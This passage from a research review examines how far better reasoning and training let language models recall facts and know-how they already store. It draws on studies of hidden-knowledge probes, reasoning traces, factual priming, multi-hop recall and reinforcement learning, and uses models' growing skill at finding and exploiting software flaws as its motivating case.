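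The first two tests require control over training, so outsiders can try them only on smaller models with public weights. The closest public evidence comes from Opus 5. If Anthropic did keep security tasks out of its training, the unlocking account predicts that it should be good at security anyway. Anthropic reports that it comes close to Mythos 5 at finding flaws but is well behind at exploiting them. This gap may mean that general ability is enough for finding flaws while exploiting them takes practice, or it may have nothing to do with security training, since Mythos 5 belongs to a different and more expensive class of model. In AISI's simulated network attacks, though, the two models performed about equally well.

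### How the explanations can combine

Targeted training in a field can work by drawing out knowledge a model already holds. The apprentice who passed the exam but didn't think of the coil might think of it after a month of working on stalling cars. That month is targeted training, but the apprentice had already learned about the coil by studying.

Reinforcement learning can work in the same way, but it needs some successes to reward, and better general coding may supply the first few. Millidge argues that something similar happened at Anthropic, where earlier work on coding gave the models enough initial skill to learn from security tasks. If he is right, the pretraining text supplied the knowledge, general training made it occasionally usable and security practice made it reliable. Removing any one of the three might have prevented the leap.

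More search can also be part of this sequence. A developer can run a model thousands of times, keep the few attacks that work and train the next model on them, so that it succeeds in far fewer attempts. New text can combine with better reasoning, because a model may learn a technique from a recent report and still need general planning skills to use it in a long attack. Memorised answers can inflate a model's score on an old benchmark even when the same model finds new flaws by other means.

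The unlocking account is compatible with most of these combinations, as long as the older model already held the knowledge and general improvement caused much of the gain in performance.

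## How much models know but fail to say

Better reasoning can only unlock knowledge that the older model held before the new skill appeared. A model that answers wrongly may have stored the fact and failed to recall it, so a wrong answer doesn't show that the knowledge was missing. Researchers test for unused knowledge in several ways, and their estimates of how much there is differ widely.

### The answers a model almost gave

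Before a language model writes a token, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary (about 128,000 for Llama 3). *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines the tokens ranked below the most probable one. In one example, a model names Seattle as the capital of Washington state but also gives a high probability to Olympia, the right answer. The paper's measure, Hits@k, is the share of questions for which the right answer is among the k most probable tokens.

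By this measure, the gap between knowing and saying looks enormous. Tao and colleagues asked the smaller Llama 3 model, with 8 billion weights, about well-known subjects from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia. It answered 9.8% of the questions correctly. The right answer was among its top five tokens for 48.3% of them and among its top hundred for 90.5%. (The paper's text gives 57.9% for the top five, which doesn't match its own detailed results.)

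But Hits@k gives credit far too easily. Many answers are longer than one token, so Tao and colleagues count a hit whenever one of the top k tokens shares three consecutive characters with the right answer. "New" would count as a hit for New Orleans even if the model was about to write "New York". Hits@100 checks a hundred tokens, so such accidental matches must be common. Qwen2-1.5B, a very small model, answered only 1.2% of the same questions correctly but scored 75.3% on Hits@100, and it's hard to believe it knew three-quarters of the answers.

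Another of their experiments is more convincing, because the model has to produce a whole answer. The prompt told models to write "unsure" if they didn't know. When a model did so, the team blocked that reply, took the most probable remaining informative token and let the model continue. The larger Llama 3 model's accuracy on the well-known subjects rose from 11.2% to 23.0%, the biggest gain for any model. Mistral-7B gained only 0.2 percentage points. Some of the recovered answers may be lucky guesses. So the option of saying "unsure" hides some knowledge, but much less than the Hits@k scores imply.

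### Reading knowledge from inside the model

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, begin with a definition. A model knows a fact to the extent that it ranks correct answers above plausible wrong ones. For each question, they collect many candidate answers, give each one a score and calculate

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer)

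If K is 1, every correct answer outranks every wrong one. Random scores would give about 0.5.

The scores can be external or internal. External scores use only the model's output probabilities, such as how likely it is to write the answer, or to call the answer correct when asked. The internal score comes from a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's intermediate values to estimate whether the answer is right. If the probe ranks answers clearly better than every external score, the model has what Gekhman and colleagues call hidden knowledge.

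One of their questions asks which company makes the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but B58 is also a BMW engine, and Gemma 2 9B was far more likely to answer "BMW" than anything else. The candidates included two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. The model was more likely to write the correct answer in three of those pairs, so K was 0.375. Asking the model to check each answer raised K to 0.625. The probe ranked all eight pairs correctly.

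In the full study, the team used about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels, because the answers are hard to guess. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from each of three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, and added the right answer if it was missing. The probe beat every external score for all three models and all four kinds of question. On average, K was 40% higher with the probe than with the best external score. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, mainly because Llama was much better at checking answers than at producing them. Asking a model to check an answer will therefore reveal some of the knowledge it fails to state.

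For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of the questions, the model never produced the right answer, but the probe ranked it above every wrong one. In 7.2% of the questions, the model also gave that right answer a probability below 1%. A pass@k of zero at k = 1,000 therefore doesn't prove that a model lacks the knowledge.

This depends on what the probe learned. Gekhman and colleagues trained it on 2,000 questions with labelled answers, so it could in principle have learned the facts itself. To prevent this, they removed the test questions from the training set. They also made sure that no marriage appeared in both a training question about one spouse and a test question about the other. A probe of this kind has only a few thousand weights, and it did almost as well with half the training questions, so it probably learned a general sign of correctness rather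 than a list of facts.

That general sign might still be something other than knowledge. The probe could be detecting that the model is uncertain, or that a record label's name suits a certain kind of music. The team trained it mostly on questions the model could already answer, so that it would learn to separate right from wrong answers to the same question. The comparison still isn't quite fair, because the probe learned from labelled examples and the external scores did not, and this may account for some of the 40% gap. A useful control would be to train the same kind of probe on a model that had never seen the facts. If that probe ranked the answers nearly as well, it would be using clues in the wording.

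Guessing is less of a problem for the probe than for methods that only check whether a right answer appears anywhere in the samples. The samples contained a correct answer for 44.3% of the questions, but a model may produce a right name among many without knowing which it is. Ranking that name first by luck is much less likely. On the spouse questions, the models produced roughly 200 different wrong names per question, so a random ranking would seldom put the right one first. Lucky rankings are probably more common on questions about manufacturers, because there are fewer companies to choose from.

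### Facts never stored and facts not recalled

Outsiders can't read the internal states of the largest commercial models, and the *Inside-Out* method would be very expensive on models of that size. Calderon and colleagues instead compare what a model produces with and without a strong reminder. They put 2,150 facts from Wikipedia through two tests, with eight attempts at each question:

- A model has stored a fact if it can complete the original passage, or answer a question that follows the passage, in more than half of its attempts. Passing either version is enough. The team turns reasoning off for this test so that the model can't work out the answer from other facts.
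- A model knows a fact if it can answer four questions without the passage, each in more than half of its attempts. Two questions follow the order of the source text, such as where the band Oasis played its first gig. The other two reverse it and ask which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

If a model passes the storage test but not the knowledge test, the fact is stored but not recalled. The team runs the knowledge test with reasoning off and then on, which separates the facts that a model recalls directly from those it recalls only with reasoning. These are the results for seven of the 13 models, as percentages of the facts:

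| Model | Not stored | Stored but not recalled | Recalled directly | Recalled only with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6 | 10.9 | 72.2 | 14.9 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 61.6 | 21.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.8 | 17.6 | 56.6 | 17.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.1 | 19.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1 | 31.6 | 36.2 | 8.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.7 | 28.9 | 10.4 | 3.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2 | 13.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

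The remaining 1% or less are facts that a model got right with reasoning although it had failed the storage test.

When the large commercial models fail, it is mostly because they can't recall a fact they have stored, whereas nearly all of the smallest Gemma model's failures involve facts it never stored. As the Gemma models grow from 1 billion to 27 billion weights, the share of facts not stored falls from 85% to 23%, while the share stored but not recalled rises from 13% to 32%. The larger model has stored many more facts, including many it can't recall.

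In Gemini 3 Pro, a fact's rarity reduces recall more than storage. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. The model had stored 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Of the facts it had stored, it directly recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones. In small models such as Gemma 3 4B, rarity reduces storage much more.

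The order of the question matters too. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when the question followed the order of the source text and 74% when the question reversed it. Reversed questions were generally no harder in multiple-choice form, which suggests that the models had stored the connection but had trouble producing it. This could matter a great deal for specialist work. For example, a mechanic has to work back from a stalled engine to a failing coil, even if the repair manual only describes what a failing coil does to an engine.

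The size of the "stored but not recalled" group depends partly on the definitions of storage and recall. A fact counts as stored if the model passes either of two tests, but as recalled only if it passes all four, so a fact the model can access only some of the time will usually fall in this group. The main result, that the best models have stored nearly all the facts, held when the team raised the threshold from 50% to 99%.

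The choice of facts is a more serious limitation. Calderon and colleagues took them from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles and looked for ones that models had probably stored. Even the rare facts are therefore prominent enough to appear at the top of an encyclopedia entry.

### Where storage still sets the limit

Models do much worse on specialist facts. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, engineering and software. Only an expert is meant to know the answers, such as how much heat a ton of coal coke gives off when it burns. Models get no search engine or other tools, and are told in the prompt to answer only if they are confident.

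In November 2025, GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the best accuracy on the specialist questions from Jackson and colleagues, at 39%. With reasoning on, GPT-5 knew roughly 84% of the Wikipedia facts tested by Calderon and colleagues, so it did less than half as well on the specialist questions. The comparison is rough, because Jackson and colleagues chose questions that leading models found challenging and let models decline to answer. Still, it shows that we can't assume GPT-5 has stored 95% of specialist facts just because it has stored 95% of a set of Wikipedia facts.

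A low score on AA-Omniscience could still come from poor recall. Better evidence for a storage limit is Jackson and colleagues' finding that accuracy tends to rise with size among models with public weights. General ability poorly predicted their overall index, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, partly because some capable models guess instead of declining to answer. The index therefore mixes what a model has stored with how readily it guesses.

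Larger models should be able to store more facts, because each weight can hold only a limited amount of information. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites experiments in which models stored between 2 and about 3.6 bits per weight. At 2 bits, a model with 8 billion weights could hold about 2 gigabytes, and it would need some of that for grammar and everything else it has learned. The paper also cites an estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a public database, would take about a trillion weights and 100 passes through the data. If an older model had no room for an obscure fact, better reasoning could not retrieve it.

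Larger models seem to gain broad knowledge faster than detail. *KGHaluBench* (2026) compares models of 8 to 32 billion weights with larger commercial ones. Errors that suggested the model didn't recognise the subject at all fell from 54.75% to 11.91%, while errors about the details fell by only about 25%. The paper attributes these remaining errors to a lack of deeper knowledge. But it infers this from wrong answers, and results from Calderon and colleagues suggest that a large model may have stored many of the missing details without being able to recall them.

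Scores on specialist facts have since risen quickly. By about September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, at 67%. More recent training data can't explain much of the rise from 39%, because fewer than 2% of the original questions depended on information first published in 2025. The newer models may have stored more facts, or they may have become better at recalling facts that earlier models also stored. Some of the questions are public, so training on them may also have raised scores a little.

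The unlocking account predicts that better recall explains much of this rise. Researchers could test this by taking the documents behind the AA-Omniscience questions, cutting each one off just before the answer and asking GPT-5 to continue. If GPT-5 could supply most of the answers that only newer models give unaided, it had already stored them. Calderon and colleagues designed their method to work on other collections of text, and a full run on their own benchmark costs about $500 for a leading model.

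### From facts to know-how

The answers in almost all these tests are names, dates or numbers, but much of a specialist's skill is know-how, such as knowing which check to run first and when to give up on an idea. A model could answer every factual question about ignition coils correctly and still test the stalling car at the wrong moment.

Know-how is also harder to measure. There is usually more than one good way to do a job, so a tester can't cut a document off before the answer and check whether the model supplies one missing phrase. A capable model may work out a procedure from simpler facts as it goes along, without ever having stored the procedure itself. And some know-how isn't in the training data because nobody has written it down.

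Much of the know-how in software security is written down, including working attack code with explanations. Models may store these procedures much as they store facts. If so, the results on rare facts suggest that a large model could have stored an obscure technique but rarely produce it. This is plausible, but it's an extrapolation from questions about bands and spouses to security techniques.

Researchers could adapt the ranking test from *Inside-Out* to check whether an older model already has practical know-how. They would show the model a working procedure alongside several versions that each contain a subtle mistake, then see whether the model, or a probe of its internal activations, ranks the working one first. Success would show that the model has some of the know-how, but not that it could do the job, since an apprentice can often recognise a sound diagnosis without being able to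 reach one. Opus 4.6's two working Firefox exploits are better evidence, because the model had to get every step right itself.

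## How thinking before answering retrieves stored facts

In tests by Calderon and colleagues, GPT-5 could recall about a fifth of the Wikipedia facts only after writing a reasoning trace. This is puzzling because facts like which record label signed a particular singer can't be deduced.

A language model is a stack of layers, and it writes each token by passing the text so far through the stack once, from bottom to top. If it has to answer immediately, it must find the fact in a single pass. If it writes something first, each extra token gives it more computation before it answers. Each word it writes also goes back in at the bottom of the stack, so the next pass can use that word from the first layer onwards. If the word is related to the answer, it may make the right answer more probable.

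The extra computation should help no matter what the model writes, but the words themselves should help only if they are relevant, so experiments can test the two effects separately.

### The same model with reasoning on and off

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, which can all answer with or without a reasoning trace, on two sets of 1,000 questions. SimpleQA-Verified contains realistic, difficult questions, such as the year an inventor entered a hall of fame. EntityQuestions uses fixed templates to ask about the same four kinds of fact as *Inside-Out*, such as record labels and spouses. Its questions are always simply worded, so any difficulty lies in recalling the answer.

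The team sampled up to 100 answers per question. Reasoning raised pass@k for all three models on both sets, and the gap often widened as k grew. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, reasoning nearly doubled pass@k at some values of k. Sampling without reasoning did not catch up within 100 attempts, as it should have if reasoning only made fairly likely answers more likely.

To compare models, Gekhman and colleagues reduced each pair of curves to one number. Let g(k) be the relative gain at k, which is the increase in pass@k from reasoning divided by pass@k without it. Then

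Ω = Σ k·g(k) / Σ k, for k from 1 to 100

The weights make large values of k count most, because the team wanted to know which answers a model can reach at all.

The team found no evidence that Ω was higher for questions that SimpleQA-Verified labels as needing several steps, although reasoning might be expected to help most with those. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the 95% confidence interval for these questions included zero. There were few of them, so the test could have missed a real difference. Still, the gains on simple questions can't come from breaking a problem into parts, because those questions have no parts.

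### Filler text and related facts

To test whether extra tokens alone help, the team replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning traces with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Single-attempt accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions.

To check whether the model simply worked better in reasoning mode because it had more training in that mode, Gekhman and colleagues left reasoning on but wrote "Let me think." only once. The long filler consistently did better than this short one, so length itself mattered. For example, without reasoning the model gave 2019 as the year Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. It gave the right answer, 2018, with both its own trace and the long filler, but not with the single sentence. Its own trace only restated the question and planned a web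 search, neither of which was useful.

On SimpleQA-Verified, adding filler improved results up to about 2,048 tokens, but results then fell steadily at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384. Filler never quite matched real reasoning traces. One likely reason is that it gives the model more positions to compute in but doesn't carry intermediate results back to the model's first layers, because the filler words are the same whatever the model has computed.

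Real traces for these questions rarely contain much logic. They mostly list candidate answers, related facts and plans for a search. The team suspected that the related facts made the answer easier to recall, an effect they call factual priming. To test this, they extracted the facts from each trace, removed any that repeated the question or identified the answer, and gave the rest to the model with reasoning off. The model did much better than it did with meaningless text of similar length. With reasoning on and the list in place of the trace, it did as well on EntityQuestions as it did with full reasoning, using far less text.

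Gemini 2.5 Flash incorrectly named Jitari Malla when asked for the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. It also answered correctly with reasoning off when given the list extracted from its reasoning, but it named the seventh king when given filler of the same length instead.

The list might have given the answer away, because the team kept facts that mentioned the right name in some other connection. So they ran a stricter version without any facts that contained the answer. This reduced the benefit, but the model still did clearly better with the facts than with the filler.

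Gekhman and colleagues credit priming with most of the gain from reasoning, but that may depend on how many attempts the model is allowed. On a single attempt, filler alone recovered more than half of the gain. With its normal reasoning traces, the model answered about 28% of questions correctly on SimpleQA-Verified and 57% on EntityQuestions, after the team excluded a few questions.

### When the related facts are wrong

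A model can also invent facts while reasoning toward an answer, which Gekhman and colleagues call the "hallucination trap". They had a model with web search check every fact in the reasoning traces. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of traces with only correct facts ended in a right answer, compared with 26.4% of traces containing at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

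Hard questions probably explain some of this, because they produce both more invented facts and more wrong answers. The team therefore compared traces for the same question, using only questions with at least ten traces that contained false facts and at least ten that didn't. They plotted the success rate with false facts against the rate without them. A slope of 1 would be consistent with no effect, and they found slopes of 0.84 and 0.86. So invented facts go with wrong answers even on the same question, although the effect looks smaller than the raw percentages suggest. Showing that the false facts cause the errors would take another experiment, such as inserting a false fact into a good trace and seeing whether the answer changes.

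Choosing better reasoning traces helps a little. Keeping only traces that contained facts and had no incorrect ones raised expected accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. But this relied on a checker with web access, so the gain didn't come from the model's stored knowledge alone.

### Training a model to find what it has stored

If the right intermediate steps help a model recall a fact, training might teach it to produce them. Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* that reinforcement learning does this, teaching models to navigate the knowledge they already store rather than adding to it.

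The main example is the medical code 57.95, which means the replacement of an indwelling urinary catheter in one standard system for classifying procedures. An ordinary chat model tends to guess the description directly and get it wrong. A reasoning model first recalls the chapter, then the range of codes from 57.0 to 57.99, and then the procedure.

Zhang and colleagues compared eight pairs of chat and reasoning models, including DeepSeek-V3 and its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1. On multiple-choice questions about medical codes, V3 scored 54.1% when it answered directly and R1 scored 77.8%. Asking V3 to explain its answer raised its score to 63.2%. Telling it to go through the hierarchy of codes before answering raised its score to 71.7%. When both models were given this prompt, the gap between them was 7.5 points, down from 23.7. A prompt like this doesn't contain the descriptions of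 the codes, so V3 must already have stored much of what it needed.

R1's advantage also seems to grow when there is more to recall. In another test, the models had to find the closest category shared by two patent codes. V3 did better on the shortest paths through the hierarchy and R1 on longer ones, but there were only 20 questions at each length.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the two models in each pair may also differ in other parts of their training. So the team ran their own training experiment. They looked for facts that a small Qwen model failed to recall in three attempts, and used large text collections to estimate how often each fact had appeared in pretraining. They trained the model on facts that seemed never to have appeared and tested it on facts that had appeared often. The two groups covered different kinds of relationship,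 so the model couldn't reuse answers from training.

Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the test facts from 0% to 10.1%, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same data raised it to only 0.96%. A larger Qwen model reached 7.05% with reinforcement learning and 0.64% with fine-tuning. The improvement is real but small, since the models still missed about nine in ten of the facts. The team also had to guess what the models had seen in pretraining.

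The training seems to work mainly because the model keeps learning from its own latest attempts. The smaller model reached 2.4% when the team collected correct attempts once and fine-tuned on them, but 9.62% when they kept collecting new ones as it improved, which is about as good as full reinforcement learning. Copying another model's reasoning may not teach the same skill. Zhang and colleagues read 40 wrong answers from a model trained on R1's traces. In about 80% of them, the model used words such as "wait" but never really gave up its first guess.

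Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that models don't make the best use of reasoning to recall facts by default. They told four reasoning models to "think step-by-step". On two sets of trivia and search questions, this raised scores by an average of 0.8 percentage points. On maths, it raised GPT-5.2's score by 1.2 points but slightly lowered the other three models' scores, perhaps because their training had already taught them to reason well there.

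Ma and Hewitt then used reinforcement learning to train one of the models, GPT-OSS-20B, on trivia questions from TriviaQA. Its score on TriviaQA rose from 60.1% to 70.0% by a lenient measure that ignores how the model phrases its answer. It also rose from 30.7% to 34.9% on Natural Questions, which come from Google searches, but only from 3.5% to 4.1% on SimpleQA, the larger set that SimpleQA-Verified comes from.

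The new traces didn't look any better. They averaged 107 tokens instead of 94, and often just reached the right answer sooner. Ma and Hewitt point out that the best trace for recalling a fact is whichever one most helps the model recall it, even if it doesn't look like good reasoning to a person.

Training can improve recall even when the model writes no reasoning before answering. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) instructed models to answer directly and rewarded them for correct answers. They removed test questions about any fact that appeared in training. Accuracy rose by about 27% in relative terms, averaged over three small models and three sets of questions. Before training, the models could usually produce the newly recalled answers within 256 attempts, so they probably already held most of those facts.

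This supports part of the idea that better reasoning unlocks stored knowledge, because reinforcement learning clearly can make stored facts easier to recall. But both Yang and colleagues and Ma and Hewitt trained their models on factual questions, so the equivalent for security facts would be targeted training on security questions rather than training in general reasoning. Yang and colleagues also found no meaningful improvement on SimpleQA, probably because the models gave too few correct answers to reward.

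### When one fact leads to another

Specialist work usually requires recalling several facts in sequence. The standard test is a two-hop question, such as who is the spouse of the performer of the song "Imagine". The model has to recall that John Lennon performed the song, and then that his spouse was Yoko Ono.

To name the wife of the singer of "Imagine", a model has to recall John Lennon and then recall his wife. If it reasons in writing before answering, it can write "John Lennon" and look up his wife in a later forward pass. Otherwise, it has to do both lookups in a single pass. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) explains why this can fail. The link from "Imagine" to Lennon might be in layer 20, and the fact about his wife in layer 10. Since the model runs through its layers in order, it has already passed layer 10 by the time it finds Lennon.

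Researchers tested whether models can combine separately learned facts, using invented people so that no model could have memorised the combined answer. They fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", then asked where Russ's spouse was born. The models had learned the separate facts and did well when they could write out the steps, but did no better than chance when they had to answer directly.

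The order of the layers can't be the whole explanation, though. If facts were spread randomly, they would be in the right order about half the time. Balesni and colleagues also forced one model to learn the first fact of each pair in lower layers and the second in higher ones, and it still failed. Another problem, according to evidence cited in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), is that models often find the linking name internally but then don't use it in the higher layers.

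Facts that models learn late, by fine-tuning, may also be unusually hard to combine. The models often succeeded when one of the two facts came from pretraining, or when both had appeared in the same training document. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish et al., 2026) avoided this problem by using real facts from Wikidata and keeping only questions for which a model could recall every fact separately. With reasoning off, large open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot (Kimi) and Nvidia (Nemotron) combined two stored facts only 37–64% of the time, and four or more at most 12% of the time. When the prompt supplied the facts under invented names, the same models combined two every time.

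This suggests that reasoning traces help with longer chains because writing a fact down copies it from the weights into the text, where models are much better at combining it with other facts.

The best recent models have less need to think before answering. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (2026) reports a test in which models had to answer immediately. A typical question asked who won a Nobel Prize in the year given by 1900 plus an element's atomic number. GPT-4 got 9.7% of two-hop questions right, while Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of them and 34% of three-hop questions. Filler helped here too. Gemini 3 Pro got those scores with the numbers from 1 to 300 added after the question, and without them it got 46% and 18%. Gemini 3 Pro has no official way to turn reasoning off, so there is a small chance that it sometimes used hidden reasoning.

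OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra goes further, according to *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, an informal test with 24 prompts. For one question, a model had to recall which inventor gave Belgrade's airport its name, count the letters in his surname, and name the element with that atomic number. Astra was right every time without writing any reasoning, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol was right 30% of the time. When the question described Belgrade as the capital farthest down the Danube, Astra was right 70% of the time and Sol was never right. When the model first had to work out the river from Einstein's birthplace, Astra's accuracy fell to 20%.

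One possible reason is that Astra passes text through some of its layers more than once. If the model identifies Lennon too late in the first pass to look up his wife, it could do so in the next. This is only a hypothesis, and OpenAI credits the model's greater intelligence instead.

### Why longer thinking often fails

Thinking for a long time may not help much more than thinking briefly. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, tested 14 reasoning models on three sets of factual questions, without web access, and varied how long the models thought. For most models, accuracy hardly changed. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as much text at its highest setting as at its lowest but got about the same number of questions right.

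Several models also gave more wrong answers. When GPT-5 mini's traces grew from about 300 to 3,300 tokens, its share of wrong answers on SimpleQA rose by more than 15 percentage points. For the small model gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the new wrong answers on SimpleQA were to questions it had previously declined to answer. In one trace, it first suggested that a researcher had received an honour "maybe in 2005", then made up supporting details until it was "fairly sure" of a wrong answer.

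Zhao and colleagues give a mathematical reason for the limit. Let c be the question, A the correct answer, M the trained model and R its final response. Without outside information, however long the model thinks,

I(A; R | c) ≤ I(A; M | c)

where I measures how much one thing tells you about another. In other words, the response can't contain more information about the answer than the weights already hold. If training left no trace of a fact and there are many equally plausible answers, thinking won't find it. This doesn't conflict with Gekhman and colleagues, who studied facts that the weights may hold but the model has trouble producing.

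Gekhman and colleagues mainly compared some thinking with none, while Zhao and colleagues mainly compared more thinking with less. In an appendix, Zhao and colleagues also tested models with thinking turned on and off. The table gives their SimpleQA results. The last two columns, calculated from their figures, exclude questions that a model declined to answer.

| Model | Right, thinking off (%) | Right, thinking on (%) | Right when it answered, off (%) | Right when it answered, on (%) |
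|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1 | 41.4 | 45 | 74 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0 | 22.1 | 15 | 35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6 | 22.4 | 30 | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0 | 25.9 | 38 | 36 |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0 | 3.4 | 8 | 9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8 | 3.3 | 5 | 10 |

GPT-5 improved greatly on both measures. Gemini 2.5 Flash got many more questions right, but mostly because it attempted more of them. Some apparent gains in recall may therefore come from attempting more questions. The Qwen models did not improve overall, perhaps because they had never stored most of these facts.

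Thinking helped more than it did on SimpleQA when questions required several facts, such as which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died. On a set of such questions, GPT-5's score rose from 14.6% to 64.9% with thinking on, although it declined to answer most of them with thinking off. The larger gain suggests that Gekhman and colleagues may have found no extra benefit for complex questions because they tested so few.

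### How much is left to gain in the strongest models

Gekhman and colleagues found that weaker models gained most from reasoning. Ω was highest for Qwen3-32B and lowest for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and they suggest that stronger models are better at recalling facts without reasoning. If that trend continues, reasoning should explain less of the progress of frontier models.

But Ω measures relative gains, which favours models with low starting scores. A model that goes from 4% to 8% has a relative gain of 100%, while one that goes from 50% to 70% has a relative gain of only 40%. The comparison also covers just three models. By contrast, in the data from Calderon and colleagues, reasoning brought out a far larger share of all facts for GPT-5 than for the small Gemma models, which had stored less to begin with.

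GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 had stored about the same share of the facts, and GPT-4.1 was slightly better at recalling them directly. But reasoning brought out about twice as many facts for GPT-5 as for GPT-4.1, which put GPT-5 ahead overall. GPT-5 has had reasoning training, while GPT-4.1 was only prompted to think step by step. The unlocking account predicts this result, although the two models surely differ in other ways.

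Better reasoning has less room to improve recall beyond that, since only about a tenth of the facts were stored in Gemini 3 Pro but still out of reach when it used reasoning. The gains may be much larger for obscure specialist facts.

Turning reasoning on also can't explain Mythos Preview's advantage over Opus 4.6, which could already write a reasoning trace before answering. The results from Zhao and colleagues make longer thinking an unlikely source of better recall. A more plausible explanation is that Mythos Preview thinks better, bringing up more useful facts or abandoning bad guesses sooner. Researchers could test this by asking Opus 4.6 directly for each fact in a successful Mythos Preview trace.

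## Whether reasoning learned in maths and code carries into other fields

Mythos Preview may owe its lead over Opus 4.6 to better reasoning. Most published work on reasoning training uses maths and programming problems, because a program can check the answers. If better reasoning unlocks specialist knowledge that a model already holds, what the model learns from those problems must also help it in fields the reasoning training didn't cover.

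Researchers disagree about how far it does. They also disagree about whether reasoning training teaches a model anything new in the first place.

### New ability or more reliable ability

In April 2025, Yue and colleagues compared language models before and after reasoning training. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but as the number of attempts grew, the original versions, known as base models, overtook them in maths, programming and questions about images. On one set of maths problems, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained counterpart.

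Yue and colleagues conclude that the training makes a model produce good answers it could already give more often, but makes other lines of reasoning rarer. The model gets more problems right on the first try, but may stop considering unusual approaches. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's reasoning traces, did let models solve problems they couldn't solve before.

In the best-known reply, *ProRL*, published a month later, Liu and colleagues ran reinforcement learning for much longer. Prolonged training produced strategies that base models didn't find even with extensive sampling, particularly in fields where the base models had started out badly, according to the summary in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025).

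Cheng and colleagues' results support both sides. On competition maths, their smaller base model caught up with its trained version at 64 attempts, but their larger one did not in the range they tested. On zebra puzzles, where the solver uses clues to work out who lives in which house, training extended what both models could solve. More random sampling also helped the trained models when they had many attempts. The number of attempts at which a base model catches up is therefore a rather fragile measure of what training has added.

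Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, offer a way to reconcile the two camps. They trained very small models from scratch on invented arithmetic word problems, so they knew exactly what each model had seen. Pretraining covered problems with two to ten operations. They then applied reinforcement learning to problems of different lengths, and counted an answer as correct only if every step was right.

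On problems of two to ten operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@128, matching what Yue and colleagues had found. But practice on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the base model solved only occasionally, raised pass@128 on those problems. It also raised pass@128 on problems of 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. Practice on much easier or much harder problems didn't bring the same gains. So reinforcement learning can add ability, but it needs practice problems that the model can solve only occasionally.

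*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, supports this with a different artificial task. Researchers taught a model simple rules for rewriting symbols, then rewarded it only for correct final answers. The model learned to solve new problems that the pretrained version rarely solved, even with far more attempts.

### What the newest experiments add

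Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, traced the gain from training to individual tokens. They used a small Qwen model and a copy of it trained with reinforcement learning on maths. The base model wrote solutions to 120 AIME problems, but the team used the trained model's choice wherever the two models preferred different next tokens, which happened for only about 4% of tokens.

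The base model alone had a pass@1 of 10.0%, and the trained model had 19.3%. With the borrowed tokens, the base model reached 18.4%, which closed about 90% of the gap. The base model wrote the other 96% of the text itself, so it evidently already had most of the mathematics it needed. But a borrowed token also changes everything that comes after it, and the solutions became nearly twice as long.

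Simple rules could not fully replace the borrowed tokens. Making the base model start with "Alright", as the trained model does, recovered 35% of the gain. The trained model also often writes "Wait" before checking its work, but a rule that inserted "Wait" into the base model's solutions cut its score to 4.5%. The team suggests that training may make a model better at detecting when its reasoning has gone wrong.

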